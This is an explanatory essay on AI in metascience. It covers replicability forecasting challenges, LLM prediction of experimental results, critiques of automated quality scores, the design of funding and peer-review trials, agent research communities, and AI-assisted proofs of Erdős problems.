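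In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a competition open to anyone. Teams train their methods on past replications, then score each new claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. They receive each claim's text, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect).

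The Center grades the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Here are two invented forecasters who rank four claims in the same order.

| Claim | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
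| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.28 |

Someone who knows nothing can give every claim 0.5 and be sure of scoring 0.25. The cautious forecaster beats this. The bold one doesn't, because being almost certain about claim C was so costly. The score combines three things:

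Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

If a fraction p of the claims replicate, the uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them do. Calibration error is low when the scores match the replication rates, so that about 70 percent of the claims with a score of 0.7 replicate, for example. Resolution is high when claims with high scores replicate much more often than claims with low scores.

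| Round | Teams | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

Center for Open Science staff report in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) that every team beat random numbers but none beat a constant prediction of 0.5. Round 1 used SCORE replications that the Center hadn't yet released, so no method could have looked up the answers.

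The Center then released the Round 1 outcomes for training. Teams had to submit their Round 2 forecasts by January 2026, before SCORE published its results in April, and every team's best entry beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on these two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53 for the first and 0.66 for the second. Human forecasters scored higher, at 0.76, though on a different set of claims. According to the preprint, the best models matched or beat earlier efforts on the same claims, depending on the comparison.

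Round 3 drew its claims from a separate project on health behaviour, and seven of the 15 teams did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes much of the decline in performance to poor calibration. Claims with the highest scores replicated far less often than forecast. The models had been trained on rounds where more than half of the claims replicated, which may have made their forecasts too high. The small sample also makes the result uncertain. Still, Round 3 is the closest test of how such tools perform in a field with few past replications, where funders would often want to use them.

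After Round 2, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable answer to the growing volume of research. The Round 3 predictions missed that threshold by a wide margin.

The rounds provide little evidence about reasoning models in particular, because teams could use language models, agents or older kinds of machine learning, and the Center's results don't separate them.

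### Forecasting experiments before the results are out

Language models have done better at the related task of predicting what a new experiment will find. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) was an early test that used one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

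A much larger test covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to simulate the answers of many different people, then compared those answers between experimental conditions to predict each effect. A working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The version in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts but systematically overestimated the size of effects.

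A model could do well on such a test by having read the results. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations remained high.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models and did more to prevent leakage. She gave them the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only papers whose results first appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff of April 30, 2026, that left 862 questions from 21 papers.

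The models had no web access or other tools. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, CVs and news stories, and dropped any paper that had one. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept but did recognise some of the excluded ones, which suggests this check can work. When she removed the most accurately forecast papers, in case leakage had helped with those forecasts, the models still beat her benchmark on the rest.

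Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ on an outcome. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Both benchmarks are simple, and Vivalt didn't compare the models with experts answering the same questions. The sample also favours clearly described studies, since only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions she began with could be matched closely enough to a usable result.

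The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were reasonably accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. She suggests putting more research effort into questions where the forecasts are uncertain, particularly if the answer could change a policy.

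Predicting a study's result is different from predicting whether it will replicate. A model could correctly forecast that a paper will report a large effect, only for the effect to shrink in a replication, as most of the effects in SCORE did. This is less of a worry for Vivalt's sample, because registering a randomised trial leaves less room for selective reporting. To test whether the two kinds of prediction are related, one could have a model forecast each effect from a description of the study, without the published result. One could then check whether papers that report much larger effects than forecast replicate less often.

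### Hullman's objection

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that using such scores to sort good science from bad could be harmful even if the forecasts become much more accurate. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026), she separates integrity checks from quality judgements. An integrity check tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example whether its citations exist and its code produces its numbers. A paper that fails has a definite problem, but one that passes may still be worthless. Hullman thinks AI is well suited to these checks, but she objects that developers of AI reviewers go on to rank papers by replicability, robustness or preregistration, as if researchers had already established that these measure quality.

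One of her examples is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of analytic choices and report all the results. When many teams use the same data to answer one question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, they routinely reach a wide range of answers. Ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to adjust for a player's position, produce 2^10 = 1,024 possible analyses.

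If 80 percent of the analyses find a bias, that doesn't necessarily mean there is an 80 percent chance that the bias is real. Somebody chose which analyses to include rather than sampling them at random, and adding another questionable option could change the percentage without any new data. The analyses may also address different questions. Adjusting for position compares defenders with defenders, while leaving it out compares all players, and both comparisons could be correct.

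AI makes this harder because an author with an agent can, with little effort, try thousands of analyses and report one that happens to survive the usual checks. Hullman cites a formal model by Fishman and Sekeres, who estimate that the roughly 50 robustness checks in a typical economics paper would have to increase to about 7,000 to keep the same protection against false findings. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including how much AI reduces the effort of running an analysis.

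Running that many checks may soon be practical. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) has already applied automated sensitivity analysis to thousands of published papers. Somebody would still have to decide which of the 7,000 analyses make sense, and Hullman points out that there is no good theory for interpreting them all together.

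She also argues that replicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A real effect can fail to replicate because the study was too small or noisy, and a false one can replicate every time if each study repeats the same measurement error. If the walkers in the walking experiment always took the memory test in the afternoon, and the test were easier then, the gap would replicate even if walking had no effect.

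If a journal rewards high robustness scores, authors will put more work into passing robustness checks and less into things nobody scores, such as better theories. Hullman thinks early work on language models might have done badly on such checks, because its gains depended heavily on how people tested them. Having a person make the final decision doesn't solve the problem, since busy reviewers tend to rely on the automated flags.

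She would allow AI in peer review, but she wants developers to state what a score is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, and how it could mislead. A score's usefulness can depend on the decision. In one worked example, she used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to examine when a replication result would improve a reviewer's decision. The result helped in judging how strong the evidence was relative to the noise, but not in judging whether the effect had the right sign.

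### What the data say about each side

SCORE's results support much of Hullman's case. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success to their results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest figure came from a measure that pools the original data with the new data, so a positive original result counts toward success. Some of the lowest figures came from measures that count a replication as a failure if its effect is much smaller or much larger than the original. Robustness rates also depend on the definition. According to the Center for Open Science, 34 percent of SCORE's reanalyses came very close to the original effect, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Anyone who trains a model to predict "replicability" or "robustness" has to choose one of these definitions.

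Tyner and colleagues also caution that nobody knows the optimal replication rate. Exploratory research should produce many false leads and an occasional big success, so a funder that avoided low-scoring claims could end up funding the safe projects that Nielsen and Qiu complain about.

The argument for using scores is that researchers can replicate only a small share of findings. SCORE involved 865 researchers but completed replications for only 164 papers, and the choice of papers depended heavily on feasibility. The Center for Open Science argues that fast automated assessment could direct effort to claims that are important but uncertain. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried something similar with human forecasts in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, using market prices to select which studies to replicate.

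The challenge results give a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose a funder has 1,000 claims and can afford 200 replications. At Round 3's rates, picking 200 claims at random would find about 108 that fail to replicate. Picking the 200 with the lowest scores would find about 142, roughly a third more for the same money, because only 29 percent of the bottom fifth replicated. The true benefit is probably somewhat smaller, since the Center calculated these rates from each team's best entry, which it could identify only after seeing the outcomes.

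The same scores would make a poor filter for publication. If a journal had rejected the bottom fifth of claims, 33 percent of the rejected claims in Round 2 and 29 percent in Round 3 would have replicated. If readers had trusted the top fifth, 22 percent in Round 2 and 39 percent in Round 3 would have failed to replicate. Mistakes are more serious in publication decisions because a wrong rejection could keep a good paper from being published, while a mistake in a replication queue wastes one replication.

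I think using scores to choose which claims to replicate answers part of Hullman's objection. Her strongest points concern scores that decide what journals publish, and choosing replications can tolerate a less reliable score. The replications also test whether the scores work. But the lowest-scoring claims aren't always the best to test. A replication is most useful when its result could change what people do, so a claim that scores 0.5 and supports a national school policy may be a better choice than an obscure claim that scores 0.1.

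Gaming would still be a problem. The papers in SCORE date from 2018 or earlier, when authors had no reason to write for a replicability model, so the tests can't show how accurate the scores would be once careers depended on them. One model responded to language style, which suggests that authors might raise their scores just by rewording their papers. In a replication queue, researchers with weak findings would benefit most from an undeserved high score, because it would help them avoid a test. A funder could guard against this by choosing some of the claims to test at random. If the high-scoring claims in that group began to fail more often, the funder would know that the scores were becoming less accurate.

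## Can agents help test new ways of funding, reviewing and organising science?

A funder that uses scores to choose replications can find out within a few years whether the scores work. It is much harder to find out whether one way of awarding grants leads to more discoveries than another.

### Why funding schemes are hard to compare

In a February 2022 essay, *The trouble in comparing different approaches to science funding*, Nielsen and Qiu gave three reasons why funding schemes are hard to compare. A few rare successes account for most of what a scheme achieves, and a sample can easily miss them. Conditions change, so a scheme that worked in 1990 may not work now. A scheme also affects who applies, so a trial that splits one pool of applicants in two misses part of the scheme's effect.

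Big successes are so rare that even an ideal randomised trial can fail to detect a large improvement. Suppose 1 percent of grants lead to a breakthrough under the old scheme and 2 percent under a new one. A funder that awards 100 grants under each scheme should expect one breakthrough from the old and two from the new. But about 39 percent of the time, the old scheme will produce at least as many breakthroughs as the new one by luck.

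The usual formula for the number of grants needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its "power"). For rates of 1 and 2 percent, this gives

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

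| Success rate, old scheme | Success rate, new scheme | Grants needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |

A funder that awards 200 grants a year under each scheme would need more than 11 years to reach 2,300. If it then takes ten years to recognise a breakthrough, the trial would take more than two decades. Even then, it would count all breakthroughs equally, though one could be worth more than the rest put together.

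Funders seldom set up even the simpler comparisons. The NIH's New Innovator Award, announced in 2007, has clearly supported impressive research, but the agency didn't run it as an experiment, so it is hard to say whether the winners would have found money elsewhere. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a chapter on the economics of grants, suggests that agencies compare the scientists they fund with a control group. This has some political support in the United States. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, note that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed the National Science Foundation to experiment with how it reviews and funds research.

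### What agents could and couldn't change

Somebody has to read the files and decide which grants led to a breakthrough. At two hours each, 4,600 grants would take one person about five years. Agents could do a first pass in far less time, but their mistakes matter more because breakthroughs are rare.

Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of the real breakthroughs and wrongly labels 1 percent of the other grants as breakthroughs. It would report rates of 1.9 and 2.8 percent instead of 1 and 2 percent. The false labels make the difference harder to detect, so the funder would need about 4,500 grants in each arm. If people checked every grant the agent labelled a breakthrough and corrected the false labels, the funder would need only about 2,600 in each arm, and people would have only about 120 files to read.

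Agents could also make much larger historical studies affordable, by coding tens of thousands of old grants. But nobody assigned those grants at random, and the schemes differed in several ways at once, as in the 2011 comparison that Nielsen and Qiu cite in favour of funding people. Ricón's blog Nintil describes two idealised extremes. A funder of projects expects a definite deliverable and stops paying if the work misses its goals, while a funder of people gives them generous support with no further reviews, in effect life tenure. Most real schemes lie in between. An agent could read the terms of several hundred schemes and look for pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the length of the grant. Comparing those pairs would give better evidence than comparing two famous programmes, though the paired schemes might still have attracted different applicants.

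Agents can read more files, but the number of past breakthroughs is fixed. If a field had 30 breakthroughs in 20 years and ten funders supported the work, even a complete record would contain only about three per funder. Agents also can't shorten the wait for new grants to produce results.

Funders could shorten the wait by measuring something more common that happens sooner, such as whether other laboratories take up a grant's methods within three years. If the rates in the two arms were 20 and 30 percent, 290 grants in each arm would be enough to detect the difference. But an early measure risks favouring schemes that produce early results, and a 100-year grant would probably look like a failure. Before relying on any early measure, a funder would want to know which early signs tended to come before a breakthrough. Agents could test this by coding those signs in the historical records of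 grants from the 1990s.

### Trials of AI in peer review

Peer review is easier to experiment on, because a big conference collects tens of thousands of reviews in a few weeks. In the best trial so far, an AI system gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI conference that received 11,603 submissions (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

An hour after a reviewer in the treatment group submitted a review, the system checked each comment for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and suggested how to fix them. The reviewers knew the feedback came from a language model and could ignore it. The system never changed a review itself. Because reviews were chosen at random to receive feedback, differences between the groups can be attributed to the feedback.

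About 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, which grew by an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. This is good evidence that AI can improve the text of a review. Testing whether the conference then accepted better papers would require an independent measure of which papers were good.

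The AAAI conference went further for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human reviews. This was the first full-scale use of official AI reviews on live submissions at a major conference. But because every paper got one, the pilot had no control group to show how the AI reviews affected decisions. Withholding them from a random tenth of the papers would have created a control group of about 2,300.

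Many reviewers have started using AI without waiting for trials. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, in which over half of the reviewers had used AI tools while reviewing, sometimes against the rules. Their use could range from checking grammar to generating the whole review. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis that identified over 15,000 ICLR 2026 reviews, about 21 percent of the total, as entirely AI-generated. The detection software used for this count makes some mistakes, but the true share would still be large even if many of the labels were wrong.

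Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use AI. In computer architecture, ISCA 2026 prohibits it, while ASPLOS 2026 permits it if reviewers disclose it, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026). One reason for caution is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into an outside tool may reveal unpublished work. The two policies don't make a good natural experiment, because the conferences differ in other ways and an unknown number of reviewers may ignore the ban.

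### When reviewers are overloaded

The pressure to use AI comes largely from the growing number of papers. AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before. Submissions to ICML, another big AI conference, also more than doubled.

In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) use mathematical models to show how overloading peer review can lead to even more submissions. As submissions rise, journals run short of suitable reviewers. They then turn to less qualified people or ask the same people to review more, so reviews become less accurate. Authors notice that a weak paper now has a better chance of acceptance, and more of them submit to journals that would once have been out of reach.

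A simplified example with invented numbers shows the cycle. A journal receives 1,000 strong papers, and researchers with 3,000 weak papers are deciding whether to submit theirs too. Acceptance is worth 10 units to a researcher, and submitting takes 1 unit of effort and delay. Careful reviewers accept 5 percent of weak papers, so submitting one brings an average benefit of 0.5 units. That is less than the effort and delay involved, so the researchers send their weak papers elsewhere.

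If the reviewers become busier and start accepting 15 percent of weak papers, submitting one is worth 1.5 units, so researchers submit all 3,000 and the workload quadruples. If the reviewers also accept only 70 percent of the strong papers, the journal publishes 700 strong papers and 450 weak ones. It used to publish only strong papers, mostly because researchers with weak papers didn't submit them.

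AI writing tools can start this cycle even if reviewers remain as careful as ever. If the tools cut the effort of submitting to 0.4 units, a 5 percent chance of acceptance is enough to make an attempt worthwhile. To deter weak papers, reviewers would have to accept fewer than 4 percent of them. When submitting takes less effort, reviewers therefore have to judge papers more accurately as well as keep up with the volume.

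An AI reviewer could help if it is good at catching weak papers. But authors can run the same model on their drafts and fix whatever it flags, which will sometimes improve the science and sometimes only hide the weakness. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* reports that authors in computer architecture used to find bad papers hard to understand even with significant effort, but now find that they obviously lack depth. If they are right, reviewers can still spot a bad paper fairly quickly.

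A conference could test whether AI reviewing slows the cycle, but the trial would have to randomise venues or years rather than papers, because authors respond to the acceptance rate they expect at the venue as a whole. There are far fewer venues and years than papers. The problem Nielsen and Qiu raise about who applies is as serious here as in funding.

### Can AI choose the better project?

Funders also have to judge research before it is done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety, where the success of research is often hard to measure.

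Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

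The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have done so 77 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and every other model's score was close enough to that to be explained by chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test isn't precise enough to rank the models reliably, but the gap between Fable 5 and people is too big to be only noise.

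When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When they weren't shown that question, they scored 17 points higher on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48 percent at its lowest effort setting, but it didn't consistently help the other models.

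Being good at other work doesn't seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

The human figure of 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A funder's hardest choices are between proposals near the cut-off, where experts may agree no more often than that. The researchers also worked fast, spending about ten minutes on each proposal including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than results,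 as nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones worked.

Models do much better when the problem is already fixed and they only have to design the experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat a demanding expert baseline at this. At least two of 24 people with relevant research experience attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The participants spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and had the same computing budget as the models. They also used the same AI coder, so the result reflects skill at choosing experiments rather than writing code.

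Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test partly measures conformity, because it would count a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody else had pursued it.

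For a funder, this suggests using AI to criticise a proposal's design before using it to decide which proposals matter. An applicant who learns that the control group is too small can fix it before the panel meets. Using AI to rank proposals would again raise Hullman's worry about scores that stand in for quality, with even less evidence behind the scores.

### How a funder could test an AI selector

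UKRI's planned trial on past applications should quickly show how often an AI system and human reviewers agree. It will be less useful for judging who was right when they disagree. If the AI system gives a high score to a proposal that the panel rejected, the project may never have been carried out, which would leave no outcome to check. The system's training data may also include reports of the funded projects' later success, which would make its judgement look better than it is.

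A forward-looking trial would avoid both problems. Suppose a panel and an AI system each choose 100 proposals from the same pool, and 80 proposals are on both lists. Those 80 can't show which selector is better. The funder could pay for all 120 proposals that either selector chose, and compare the 20 that only the panel chose with the 20 that only the AI system chose. This is more efficient than randomising the entire pool, because all the information comes from the disagreements. The same design would also work for other rules, such as funding by variance.

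Still, 20 projects on each side are far too few for counting breakthroughs. The funder would have to pool many rounds or use an early measure, despite its biases. But rounds held far apart may not be comparable, because the AI system will probably have changed in between.

### Communities made of agents

Agents could instead take the place of the scientists in an experiment. A researcher could create two communities of agents, give them different rules and see which one makes more progress. The researcher could then run 2,300 projects under each set of rules without waiting decades, limited by the cost of computing.

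In *AgentRxiv* (2025), an early example, each "laboratory" is a group of agents that plans a study, runs it and writes a report. The laboratories upload their reports to a shared server, modelled on the preprint servers where human scientists post papers before peer review. As soon as a report appears, other laboratories can search the server, which returns the reports most similar to their query. The agents then try to improve on what they read.

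In the main experiment, the laboratories looked for better ways of prompting a small language model to solve the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. The model started at 70.2 percent. A laboratory that could read its own earlier reports raised this to 78.2 percent, while one that could not stalled between 73 and 74 percent. This comparison suggests that the gain came from building on earlier reports and not only from making more attempts. Three laboratories that shared their reports reached 79.8 percent.

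Some of the gain may be specific to those 500 questions, since the agents kept trying methods until the score went up. The best method also raised scores on other benchmarks, but the average relative improvement was only 3.3 percent, compared with 11.4 percent on MATH-500. Three laboratories also do more work than one, so measuring what sharing adds requires a comparison with three isolated laboratories that have the same total budget.

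This doesn't show that human scientists should share their results sooner. Agents don't compete for jobs, so they lose nothing when a rival uses their idea first. They read every report the software gives them, while scientists ignore most papers. All the agents may run on the same model, so a community of 50 could have less variety of opinion than five people. Their results can also be checked very quickly, because a program can score a new method on MATH-500 straight away. Sharing an unchecked result is much less risky when the next laboratory can test it in minutes than when testing it would take two years of animal experiments.

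Some findings from agents should transfer to human scientists better than others. If three laboratories of agents waste effort on the same experiment because they can't see one another's work, people would probably do the same, since the problem has the same structure for them. A finding about tenure or prestige depends on what people want and fear, which agents can at best imitate. Language models' success at predicting the results of survey experiments is only mildly encouraging, because those experiments measured survey answers, not how a profession adapts to a new rule over ten years.

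Researchers could check the method against reforms that people have already tested. For example, they could simulate distributed peer review before reading the results of the UK and German trials, then see whether the agents' choices overlap with a panel's as much as the applicants' choices did. The model's training data would have to predate those results, or the model might just reproduce them. If simulations got several such cases right, funders could use them to decide which reforms to test in a real trial.

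The findings are already useful for organising agents themselves. A company that runs thousands of research agents has to decide how many should work on the same problem, what they should share and when to abandon an idea. It can test its rules for these decisions on the agents that will follow them.

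## What have research agents discovered?

A discovery credited to an AI system may be an answer somebody had already published, a connection between facts from papers nobody had read together, or a new argument. OpenAI confused two of these in October 2025 and had to withdraw a claim about famous mathematics problems. A year later, its models were proving hundreds of new theorems.

### Connecting published facts

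The idea of making discoveries by searching the literature is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One group showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other showed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 a small trial found that it delayed attacks, but only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

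Researchers now call this method literature-based discovery. If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. This pattern produces far too many candidates. If fish oil affects 100 things in the body, and each of them plays a part in 100 diseases, there are up to 10,000 possible links, and nearly all of them will be useless. A reasoning model can read many more papers than Swanson could and judge which links look plausible, but someone still has to test those links in trials.

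### Forgotten answers to the Erdős problems

Looking for an answer that already exists is simpler. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in scattered papers and letters, and it was hard to know which ones others had since solved. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started listing them on a website. He marked a problem "open" if he knew of no solution, so an "open" problem could already have been solved.

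On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then listed ten such problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", although the model had found solutions that were already published. Weil deleted the post after Bloom objected, The Decoder reported.

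This was still useful. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney give the ten solutions in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), along with published partial progress on ten more problems. They point out that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on already-solved problems. Keyword searches can easily miss these answers. For example, Gemini found that a remark in a 1981 paper settled Problem 1089, according to Scientific American. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly through this kind of search, which saves mathematicians time but doesn't produce new theorems.

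### From finding answers to proving them

Forgotten solutions also made it hard to tell when a model had done something new. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333. He believed it was the first one that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. Another AI-solved problem, number 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

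Problem 728 was the first that held up. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, wrote it out in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the website's wording was vague, and the first proof settled a version that Erdős may not have meant. Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the right one, so users had to decide what Erdős was asking and get the AI systems to prove that. They then searched for an earlier solution and found none.

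In a larger test, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open. People graded 200 of its candidate solutions, and only 13 (6.5 percent) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Eight or nine of these were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five. People therefore graded roughly 40 or 50 candidates for each new result.

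Automatic checking removes most of that reading. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 formally stated problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. *Eureka* (2026) notes that a simpler loop, in which a model writes a proof in Lean and revises it until the checker accepts it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, re-examined those nine results and found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had clearly resolved. They also repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Many Erdős problems were also obscure, so if one stayed open for 50 years, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone tried it.

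Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a test from a fixed list of 68 problems. Bloom chose problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five AI models got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. These results may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

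The models in this test could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on different conjectures, access to the same collection made no difference to accuracy. So search seems to matter a lot for finding old solutions and much less for proving new results, perhaps because a model has already learned much of the relevant mathematics in training.

### The unit distance proof

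In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced the first historically important proof from an AI model, disproving a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The model constructed sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε above zero.

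Each point in the grid can be treated as a complex number, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². So in a grid with spacing 1/5, the point 3/5 across and 4/5 up from another is exactly one unit away from it. In total, each point away from the edge has 12 points one unit away. With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36. But the finer grid has 169 times as many points in the same area, and as the number of points increases, the number one unit away from each point grows more slowly than any fixed power of the total.

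The AI proof gets round this by using bigger and bigger number systems in place of the grid. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version:

1. Take a number system in which every number has f different complex versions. Each number then becomes a point with f complex coordinates, and the system's whole numbers form a regular lattice.
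2. Keep the points of a suitably scaled lattice that lie in a large box.
3. Choose the system so that a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number moves a point by only one unit in each coordinate, so most points stay inside the box.
4. Throw away all the coordinates except one. This flattens the box onto the plane without putting any two points in the same place, and every pair that differed by one of these special numbers is now one unit apart.

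The box contains at most A^f points and gives at least ½(AB)^f pairs, where A and B are both above 1 and stay the same as f grows. With n points, this means

number of pairs ≥ ½(AB)^f ≥ ½n^(1 + log B/log A)

In the ordinary grid, the average number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of points. Here both numbers grow exponentially with f, so the average number of partners remains a fixed positive power of the number of points, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

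The hard part is finding enough special numbers to keep B above 1. In the ordinary grid, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5. In the larger systems, a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. With k + 1 choices for each pair, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. Some combinations don't correspond to actual numbers, but all of them fall into classes, and dividing one combination by another in the same class gives a special number. The number of special numbers is therefore at least (k + 1)^f divided by the number of classes. A theorem from the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of number systems with at most C^f classes, for some fixed C, so a large enough k makes B as large as necessary.

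In the worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for n^ε to reach even 2. The conjecture is still false, because it covered every ε and every large n. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

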